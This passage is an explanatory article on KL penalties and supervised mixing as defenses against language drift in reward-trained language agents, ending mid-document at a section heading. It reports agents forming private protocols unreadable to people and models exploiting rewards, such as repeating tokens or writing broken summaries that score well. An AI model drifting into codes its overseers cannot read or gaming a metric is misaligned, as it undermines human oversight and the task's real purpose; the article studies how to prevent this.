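# KL regularization toward a pretrained language model as a defense against language drift

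## Why agents trained for task success stop speaking plain English

Language drift occurs when an artificial agent's language moves away from human usage during training for reward. Developers commonly train a neural network on human text until it writes fluent English, then give it a task, such as negotiating a deal or describing a picture to a partner, and train it further only on task success. As the task score rises, the agent's sentences often become ungrammatical, or stay grammatical but lose their meaning, as Lewis and colleagues saw in 2017 with negotiating agents. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) reports that agents trained together for task reward frequently develop private protocols, and that attempts to translate these back into natural language are unreliable. The usual defense is KL regularization, which subtracts from the reward a penalty that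 grows with the statistical distance between the agent and a model of human language.

### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example. After "The quick brown fox", the model outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to one, and a good model gives "jumps" a large share. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state, so the language model is itself the policy.

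The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These products are tiny, so practitioners add the logarithms of the word probabilities instead. For example, a model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 words would give any nine-word sentence a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

Maximum-likelihood training, also known as supervised training, adjusts the model to make human sentences as probable as possible. It minimizes the loss

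L = − Σ log π(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where the words w come from a human corpus. Every word that a person wrote is a target, and the loss is large wherever the model thought that word unlikely.

Policy-gradient training works from the model's own output. The model writes a sentence by sampling from its policy, the sentence has some effect, and a number comes back, the reward r. Training then makes a sentence more probable if it earned more than usual and less probable if it earned less. The simplest version is an algorithm from 1992 named REINFORCE. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to text and compared its update with the supervised one. Let o stand for the raw scores that the network gives to all words before it turns them into probabilities, and let 1(w) be a list of zeros with a single one at word w. The gradients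 at each step are

maximum likelihood: ∂L/∂o = π − 1(human word)

REINFORCE: ∂L/∂o = (r − r̄) · (π − 1(sampled word))

where r̄ is an estimate of the average reward. The two lines are nearly the same. In REINFORCE, however, the word the agent happened to choose has replaced the human word as the target, and the factor r − r̄ determines whether the update pushes toward that word or away from it. If r carries no information about English, neither does the update.

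*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) draws the same contrast from the opposite direction, by rewriting maximum likelihood as a policy gradient with its own reward. The reward is 1/π(w) for the word that appears in the corpus and zero for every other word. Supervised training therefore rewards the model for producing the word a person used, and the reward is largest where the model found that word least likely. Training for task success replaces this reward with a task reward.

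Agents start from English because a random policy, choosing from some 10,000 words to build sentences of 10 to 30 words, almost never produces one that gets any reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start in any reasonable time. They estimated that after supervised training, a model chooses among roughly 50 words at each step instead of 10,000, so reward can begin to guide it. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) also treats the human corpus as just a reasonable initialization. Once reward training begins, nothing keeps the agent near its starting point.

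### A reward that any shared code can earn

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyze the problem in a game small enough to solve on paper. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". A listener reads the message and presses a red or a blue button. Both receive a reward of 1 if the listener presses red for the triangle or blue for the square. Their expected reward is

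J = Σ p(o) · S(m | o) · L(a | m) · R(o, a)

summed over observations o, messages m and actions a, where S is the speaker's policy and L the listener's. The message appears in both policies but not in the reward R. If the speaker and the listener exchange the two messages everywhere, J stays exactly the same. A pair for whom "push red" means "press the blue button" scores a perfect 1, and so does a pair that speaks English.

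The number of such codes grows quickly with the number of messages and situations. Ten messages for ten situations allow 3,628,800 one-to-one codes, including English, and all of them earn the same reward.

Where training ends up depends on where it starts. Jacob and colleagues describe the speaker by θ_S, the probability that it sends the English message, and the listener by θ_L, the probability that it acts on the message's English meaning. The gradient for θ_S is proportional to θ_L − ½, and the gradient for θ_L to θ_S − ½, so each agent moves toward whatever the other is already doing. They prove that if the two probabilities add up to less than 1 at the start, the pair converges to the reversed code. A listener that starts at 0.6, on the English side, with a speaker at 0.3 will therefore end up pressing blue for "push red" every time. They also prove that, in this game, a listener that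 starts above ½ does not drift if it plays with two identically initialized speakers that have different reward tables. Both proofs concern agents with a single parameter each, and Jacob and colleagues leave richer agents to later work. The symmetry of the reward, however, holds for richer agents too, in any game where the score depends on what the listener does and not on what the speaker said.

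### KL divergence and the anchor

Telling the English code from the reversed one takes a second quantity besides the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that people who see the triangle say "push red" with probability 0.9 and "push blue" with probability 0.1, and that a speaker in training now says each half the time. Then

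KL(speaker, people) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the speaker then reverses the code and says "push blue" nine times in ten, the divergence rises to 1.76 nats, while the task reward can be as high as it was in English. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. It also depends on their order. For the half-and-half speaker, KL(people, speaker) is 0.37 nats.

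The people in this example are the anchor, the model of human language or play that training is meant to keep the agent close to. In technical papers, the anchor is usually called the "reference policy". In practice it is most often a frozen copy of the agent from the end of supervised training, so it includes any errors in English the agent learned during that training.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) give two theorems about how far each kind of training lets a model drift from human language. They consider a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They define drift as KL(human language, policy), averaged over prompts. When the outcome reward is the only training signal, drift has no upper limit, because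 the reasoning can become arbitrarily different from human language without lowering the reward, as the message can in the button game. Supervised training limits drift because the training set is a fixed distribution at a fixed distance from human language, and a model whose loss on that set never rises cannot move arbitrarily far from it.

The theorem about rewards shows only that the reward does not guarantee English. Sullivan and Koller stress that the reward permits drift but does not by itself cause it. Divergence in this order also goes to infinity as the policy's probability for any one sentence that people use falls toward zero, which can happen to a model whose output still reads well. Measuring how far an agent actually drifts, and in what direction, requires experiments.

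### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sort drift into three kinds, each with its own measure.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) give the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?". The partner doesn't need the dropped words, and agents trained only to complete the task have "no incentive to preserve the initial language structure". A language model gives broken sentences a low probability, so it can detect the change without any knowledge of the task.

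Semantic drift is a mismatch between words and what they literally describe. Lazaridou and colleagues trained several speakers, one of which described a picture with "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. The sentence is grammatical, so detecting the error requires the picture. They measure this drift with the probability that a captioning model assigns to the sentence given the picture.

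In pragmatic drift, a sentence is fluent and true, but the agents read a meaning into it that a human listener would not. In one round, the speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which one it meant. The listener that had trained with this speaker picked correctly, presumably because the two had settled on some further meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. Checking the sentence for grammar and truth would not reveal the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues use the gap between the speaker's success with its training partner and its success with people as a proxy for pragmatic drift.

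### Two games for measuring drift

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a translation game in which every English message can be compared with a correct English sentence. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The listener sees only the English and writes German. Both begin with supervised training on translated TED talks, then play on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 images with captions in French, English and German. During play, the listener still trains by maximum likelihood on the correct German caption. The speaker trains with REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability the listener assigns to that caption. The correct English caption is used only to grade the message, not to train the agents during play. Lee and colleagues also capped each message at the length of the French source, because the speaker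 had no explicit incentive to end its sentences and tended to repeat the same word.

The grade is a BLEU score, a standard measure in machine translation. BLEU calculates the share of words in a translation that also occur in a human reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Against the reference "a child sitting on a rock formation", the translation "a child sits on a rock" matches on five of its six words and three of its five word pairs. BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set, and the score is usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

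The game yields two BLEU scores. The German score measures how well the pair does its task, and a drop in the English score from its level before play indicates drift. The drop matters more than the level because BLEU also penalizes good paraphrases ("sits" for "sitting"). The English score also doesn't distinguish bad grammar from wrong meaning. Lu and colleagues, who reused the game, therefore added a language model's score to measure grammar. To measure meaning, they tested whether a separate network could find the right image among twenty from the English message alone.

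The referential game of Lazaridou and colleagues is closer to conversation. The speaker sees two pictures, a target and a distractor, and sends a sentence to the listener, who sees the same pictures and has to pick the target. The speaker gets a reward of 1 if the listener picks correctly and −1 otherwise. The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic images with about six human captions each, and the harder rounds pair similar images. Most of the speakers build on a captioning model, which has learned from human captions to describe one picture without considering a distractor. Its sentences may be accurate but fit both pictures, which doesn't help the listener, so the speaker has to learn to avoid such sentences.

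The design also varies the listener. A joint listener learns alongside the speaker, so the two can adapt to each other. A fixed listener learns beforehand from human captions chosen to distinguish the target. Humans then play as listeners with the trained speakers, which reveals pragmatic drift that the translation game does not show.

### Where an anchor can act

An anchor can enter the reward as a penalty. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the objective in its current notation as the expected reward minus β · KL(policy, anchor), where β, the KL coefficient, is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. The anchor can also enter through the training data, if the agent continues supervised training on human sentences while it trains for reward. A second modality can ground the words, as when Lee and colleagues add a reward for messages that match the image paired with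 the sentence. Developers can also freeze the language model, draw several sentences from it, and train only the choice among them. In games such as Diplomacy, where an agent must choose moves as well as words, the anchor can be part of the planner, which looks for strong moves but subtracts a penalty of λ for each nat by which its plan departs from human play.

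## How the KL penalty works

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the anchor. Let x be the input (a picture, say, or a conversation so far), y the message, π the policy and ρ the anchor. The objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, ρ)

where the messages y come from the policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, implement it as a change to the reward of each message:

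R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The subtracted term, averaged over messages sampled from the policy, equals β · KL(π, ρ). If training has made a message ten times as probable as it is under the anchor, the penalty for sending it is β · ln 10, or about 2.3β. If a message has become less probable than it is under the anchor, the term is negative, so subtracting it raises the reward.

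### The policy that maximizes the objective

The best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single input, the objective is

J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β · ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

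π\*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

J = −β · KL(π, π\*) + β · ln Z

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the one best policy. Its probabilities are the anchor's, each multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on training language models.

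Suppose an agent can send three messages, and the one people use least earns the most.

| | Anchor | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Message B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Message C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Expected reward | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.98 |
| KL from anchor (nats) | 0 | | 0.30 | 2.18 |

At β = 1, the agent doubles its expected reward with a divergence of 0.30 nats and still uses all three messages. At β = 0.2, it sends C almost every time, and the divergence is close to its maximum for this reward, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, which the agent would reach by sending only C.

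The formula also gives the odds between any two messages a and b:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = ( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two messages earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the anchor does. Under the task reward alone, any proportion would be equally good. For example, if the anchor makes "is it a cat?" a thousand times as probable as "is cat?", and the partner understands both equally well, the optimal policy keeps the odds at a thousand to one for any positive β. The short form becomes more probable than the full question only if its reward is higher by more than β · ln 1000, or about 6.9β. A message with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero whatever its reward.

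In practice, training only approaches π\*. Ziegler and colleagues checked this using a reward that they could compute, a classifier's score for how positive a continuation of a book excerpt is. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the anchor and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policies still earned well below the optimal reward for their divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences, they could not draw enough samples to make the comparison.

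### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In Bayesian inference, the posterior is the prior distribution multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π\* is a posterior of this form, with the anchor as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Since J equals −β · KL(π, π\*) plus a constant, training with the penalty amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

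Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring message, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that neither a bad reward nor too little exploration causes it, since the best policy would collapse even under a perfect reward. Collapse matters even for a translator or summarizer that needs only one good output, they argue, because a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor.

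The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A rule against curse words, for example, defines a target in which sentences with curse words have probability zero and all others keep their relative odds. A developer can reach that target without training, by discarding outputs that contain curse words. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, because maximizing reward without the divergence term leads to degeneration, and some methods work well by minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning.

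The analogy with Bayesian inference is weakest for β, the weight on the KL penalty. In ordinary inference the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here the developer sets its strength by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such settings. Their account also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments on training from human preferences.

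### Computing the penalty word by word

Summing over every possible message is out of the question. With 10,000 words and messages of 14 words, there are 10⁵⁶ of them. In practice the agent writes a message, and a program compares the probabilities that the two models give to the words in it. The probability of a message is a product over its words, so the log-ratio is a sum:

ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = Σ ln( π(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) / ρ(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

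Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* gives code for computing the penalty. The policy generates a message one token at a time, and then both models process the finished message in a single pass. For each token in the message, the program subtracts the anchor's log-probability from the policy's, then adds up the differences. Suppose the policy wrote "a red tent" with word probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and the anchor gives the same words 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, which add up to 0.47 nats. Only the first word, where the policy departed furthest from the anchor, raises the penalty.

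This sum is correct on average but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that it can even come out negative, which a true divergence never is. They propose a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which reduces noise by replacing part of a random quantity with its average. Most training code uses simpler formulas, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained in a blog post. Let u be the anchor's probability for the sampled word divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

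k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ · (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

k1 is the plain log-ratio. k3 adds the term u − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so it leaves the mean unchanged and usually cancels some of the noise. k2 is biased but accurate when the two models are close.

The half-and-half speaker from the button game, at 0.51 nats from people who say "push red" nine times in ten, shows the difference.

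| | Value if it says "push red" (u = 1.8) | Value if it says "push blue" (u = 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

k3 has the right average and a much narrower spread than k1. This holds only if the words come from the policy being scored. On words from any other source, according to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page of software documentation, the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

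### In the reward or in the loss

An estimator of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the penalty on each message and how often the policy produces that message, and the true gradient includes both effects. Subtracting the penalty from the reward treats the penalty as a fixed number, so it captures only the change in frequency. Adding the penalty to the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in the penalty on the messages already sampled.

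The KL penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, and both are common. Training from human preferences with the algorithm PPO usually puts it in the reward. GRPO, an algorithm popular for training models to reason, puts k3, an estimate of the divergence, in the loss. For the half-and-half speaker, the true gradient of the divergence with respect to the raw score of "push red" is −0.55. Training moves against the gradient, so it should raise that score.

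| | Average gradient, penalty in the reward | Average gradient, penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.55 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.28 | −0.55 |
| k3 | −0.15 | −0.40 |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove the results for the loss in general. Differentiating k1 gives zero on average, so it adds noise but no pull toward the anchor. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is the biased estimator. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(anchor, policy), the divergence in the other order, which leads to a different optimum once there is a reward. They regard the k3 result as a bug. With k3, the pull comes entirely from the term u − 1, which was only meant to reduce noise. Doubling that term would keep the estimate of the divergence unbiased but double the strength of the regularization.

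With k3 in the reward, the penalty can even push the speaker further from human language. Suppose the speaker has drifted and now says "push red" for the triangle only one time in twenty. For this human phrase, u is 18 and the k3 penalty is 14.1 nats, compared with 1.4 for "push blue". On average, the penalty then makes the human phrase even rarer. With k1, the penalty for the same phrase would be −2.9 nats, which would increase the reward.

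Each word in a sentence affects what the policy is likely to write next, and therefore how far the later words diverge from the pretrained model. Tang and Munos show that even k2 gives only part of the gradient for the sentence when the loss sums a separate term for each word, because such a loss ignores this effect. Putting k1 in the reward gives the full gradient if the update for each word includes the penalties on the words after it.

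Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these combinations by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Using k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. Using k1 in the loss made training unstable at some settings for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama scored 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science.

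Tang and Munos found that the way the penalty is implemented matters much less when the policy stays near the anchor. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of problems, they got about the same reward at a given divergence from k3 in the loss as from the correct gradient. This is compatible with the result from Shah and colleagues, who compared models at the same β. A model trained with k3 in the loss may end up at a different distance from the anchor than one trained with k1 in the reward, so some of the gap they found could reflect the strength of the penalty. The implementation clearly matters far from the anchor. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion by minimizing the divergence alone, k3 in the loss reduced the divergence very little, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Neither group measured language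 drift, but a penalty that contributes a zero gradient doesn't protect an agent from drift, whatever β its developers report.

In large training runs, the policy often learns from messages that a slightly older version of it wrote. None of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient in that case, but Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilized such runs, which became unstable without a penalty.

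### Fixed and adaptive β

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. In the formula for π\*, doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the anchor's outputs. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

A fixed β sets the price of divergence and leaves the amount open. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

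e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the policy's KL from the anchor is above the target, β rises and pulls the policy back, and if it is below the target, β falls. Because e is limited, β changes by at most 2% per step and takes at least 35 steps to double. The target was 6 nats when training for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones, with each continuation 24 tokens long. Ten nats is generous, since at that KL a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the anchor, though the factor per token is only about 1.5.

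Lambert traces the idea of adjusting β during training to an early version of PPO, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty.

### A likelihood bonus and two kinds of anchor

The methods called "a language model reward" or "a KL term" differ in whether they preserve variety and whether they can detect a wrong word, though papers on language drift often treat them as the same. The early papers each used a different method.

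The simplest method adds a likelihood bonus, β · ln p(y), for messages that a language model considers probable. The KL penalty contains the same term and one more:

−β · KL(π, p) = β · E[ ln p(y) ] − β · E[ ln π(y) ]

The last term is β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Without this term, the best policy always sends the same message. In the three-message example with β = 1, the reward plus the bonus comes to −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, so the agent would always send B. If all three earned the same reward, it would always send A, the most common message, whereas a KL penalty would keep the human proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bonus also favors short messages, because each additional word has a probability below one and lowers the total. Under a KL penalty, the average penalty is zero for a policy that matches the anchor, however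 long its messages are.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, compared the bonus with the full penalty. They took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy, and applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs. A frozen copy of the network served as the anchor, and the reward came from rules of composition, such as staying in key. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were part of excessive repetition. Training with either the bonus or the penalty almost eliminated this, while a network trained on the rules alone chose notes to which the anchor gave about the same probability as random ones. Listeners rated melodies from the bonus and from one version of the penalty about equally. However, Jaques and colleagues gave the bonus an advantage by sampling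 from the scores of the network trained with it instead of always choosing the highest-scoring note, which restored some variety.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network to write drug-like molecules as strings of letters. It learned to exploit the reward by repeating "N" or writing long chains of "C" (carbon), and they had to add further penalties by hand. The final network still tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and "C" was a common letter under the pretrained network.

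Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, applied the KL penalty to a referential game in which a speaker described one photograph and a listener had to find it among 128. The agents started with no language, so the penalty had to pull them toward English rather than keep them there. It used an unconditional language model trained on image captions, which had learned which captions are common in general but did not receive the picture. Havrylov and Titov call this "a weak form of grounding", since the word "red" need not refer to red. The penalty reduced the listener's success rate from 95.65% to 52.51%, the same as for a listener trained on human captions.

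An unconditional anchor also charges for being informative. Averaged over inputs, the divergence splits into two parts:

average KL(π(·|x), p) = I(x; y) + KL(π̄, p)

where π̄ is the speaker's overall mix of messages and I(x; y), the mutual information, measures how much a message reveals about the input. A speaker whose mix of messages is perfectly English still pays for everything it tells the listener. In the button game, suppose triangles and squares are equally common, so that people say "push red" and "push blue" equally often overall.

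| Speaker | Average likelihood bonus, ln p(y) | KL to an unconditional anchor | KL to an anchor that receives the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 90% consistent | −0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Random | −0.69 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Reversed code, 90% consistent | −0.69 | 0.37 | 1.76 |

The likelihood bonus does not distinguish between the English speaker, the reversed-code speaker and the random speaker. The unconditional anchor penalizes the random speaker least and the other two equally. Only the anchor that receives the same input as the speaker penalizes a word for being wrong about that input.

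In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot with a KL penalty toward a pretrained dialogue model that received the conversation so far. Training rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for signs that the user was enjoying the chat, such as cheerful replies and laughter. Without the penalty, the chatbot learned to ask a question every turn and to fill each reply to its 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Users rated the fluency of two versions without the penalty at 2.4 and 2.5 out of 7, and of three versions with it at 3.2 to 3.7. The penalty preserved quality more than it improved it, since the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did but no better ratings.

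Ziegler and colleagues applied the same construction to GPT-2, with a reward model trained on people's choices between outputs. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and according to Lambert most RLHF systems still use the penalty in 2026. Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for it: it keeps the outputs varied, it keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is reliable, and it defines part of the task in their style experiments. There, they asked people to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. A model that does not receive the excerpt being continued could help with coherence, but the anchor must receive the excerpt to keep the continuation on topic. A text-only model is likewise a poor anchor for an agent that describes pictures, because it does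 not receive the pictures.

Even the right anchor protects meaning only if β is large enough. Suppose the listener in the button game has already settled on the reversed code. For the triangle, "push blue" then earns 1 and "push red" earns 0, while people say "push red" nine times in ten. By the formula for π\*, the speaker's best policy favors the English message only if β is above 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. Below that, it favors the message that fits the listener's code.

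## Mixing supervised training with reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep an agent close to human language by continuing to train it on human sentences. They can start with supervised training and shift step by step to the reward, combine both losses in a weighted sum at every update, or alternate between a few updates on the reward and one on human text. None of these methods requires a frozen second model, but they all require the corpus throughout training.

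### The combined loss

In its simplest form, the combined loss is

L = −E[ r(y) ] − α · E[ ln π(human sentence) ]

where α, the mixing weight, sets how much the human text counts. Minimizing the second term also minimizes the forward KL from human language to the policy, since the two differ only by a constant.

Consider a single word w in a single context. Let π(w) be the probability that the agent uses it, h(w) the share of cases in which people use it, r(w) its reward and r̄ the agent's average reward. Averaging the REINFORCE and maximum-likelihood gradients over many samples shows that training changes the raw score of w in proportion to

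π(w) · (r(w) − r̄) + α · (h(w) − π(w))

Suppose people use a certain word 1% of the time, and that word earns a reward of 1 while every other word earns 0. An agent fresh from supervised training also uses it about 1% of the time, so the supervised gradient is close to zero and the reward pushes the word's frequency up. As the frequency rises, the supervised gradient grows and opposes the increase. The two balance at a frequency of 2% when the supervised weight α is 2, 10% when it is 1, and 51% when it is 0.5.

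The supervised part also restores words that the agent has dropped. If π(w) is close to zero, the agent almost never samples w, so the reward gradient for w almost vanishes, even if w would earn a high reward. The supervised gradient is then about α · h(w), which raises the probability of w.

### From likelihood to reward

MIXER, an algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues introduced in 2015, shifts gradually from supervised training to REINFORCE. It first trains on whole sentences by maximum likelihood. For the next few passes over the data, it trains the last two or three words of each sentence with REINFORCE and the rest by maximum likelihood. It then extends the REINFORCE part by another two or three words, and repeats this until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

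Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train models on their own output, because a model that has only continued human text can go wrong when it has to continue its own. They also wanted to optimize the score researchers use to judge the output. Preventing language drift was not one of their goals. The reward was BLEU for translation and image captions, and ROUGE-2 for headlines, which is the share of word pairs in a human reference that also appear in the model's text.

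| Task and measure | Supervised training | MIXER |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 29.16 |

The gains were partly specific to the metric. When Ranzato and colleagues scored the headlines with BLEU instead, the model trained for ROUGE-2 got 5.80, below the supervised model's 8.16. By the end of the schedule, the human text no longer contributes any gradient, so it gives the agent a good starting point but does not keep the agent near it. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of the schedule.

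### Adding the two losses

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained a translation model by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving. They then trained it on the sum of the likelihood and reinforcement learning objectives, with the likelihood objective weighted by α = 0.017. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences. The BLEU score rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German.

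Human raters saw no benefit from reward training. Wu and colleagues combined eight French models into one system and had people rate 500 of its translations from 0 to 6. Reward training raised the system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The sample and the BLEU gain were both small, but the result made Wu and colleagues doubt that the reward improved anything except BLEU. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's own translation data.

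Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared the mixture with reward training alone. Their model summarized CNN and Daily Mail news articles, and the reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a human one. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and a second by always choosing the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the second. In the mixed version, they weighted this loss by 0.9984 and the supervised loss by 0.0016. People then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

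| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on reward alone produced the best ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words shared with the reference, and by far the worst prose. Its summaries tended to break up into short, truncated sentences toward the end. One summary of a report on a motor race ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and a string of stray words and periods, yet it scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's summary scored 44. Adding the supervised loss restored the grammar but did not make the summary accurate, since it described Jenson Button as the teammate of a driver he did not race with. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the mixed model's ROUGE-1 score was almost as high as that of reward alone (47.03 against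 47.22).

A supervised weight as small as 0.0016 can still matter because the two losses differ in scale. The reward gradient is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often only a few hundredths. The reward gradient's direction also varies from sample to sample, so much of it cancels out, while the supervised gradient consistently points toward human text. A weight that works for one reward may therefore be wrong for another. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), which started from the same mixed loss, reports that a better reward metric led to better summaries and a lower weight on the reward.

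In all of these systems, the reward measured overlap with human text, which should limit drift. The reward in a negotiation or a guessing game doesn't include any comparison with human text.

### Alternating updates in a negotiation

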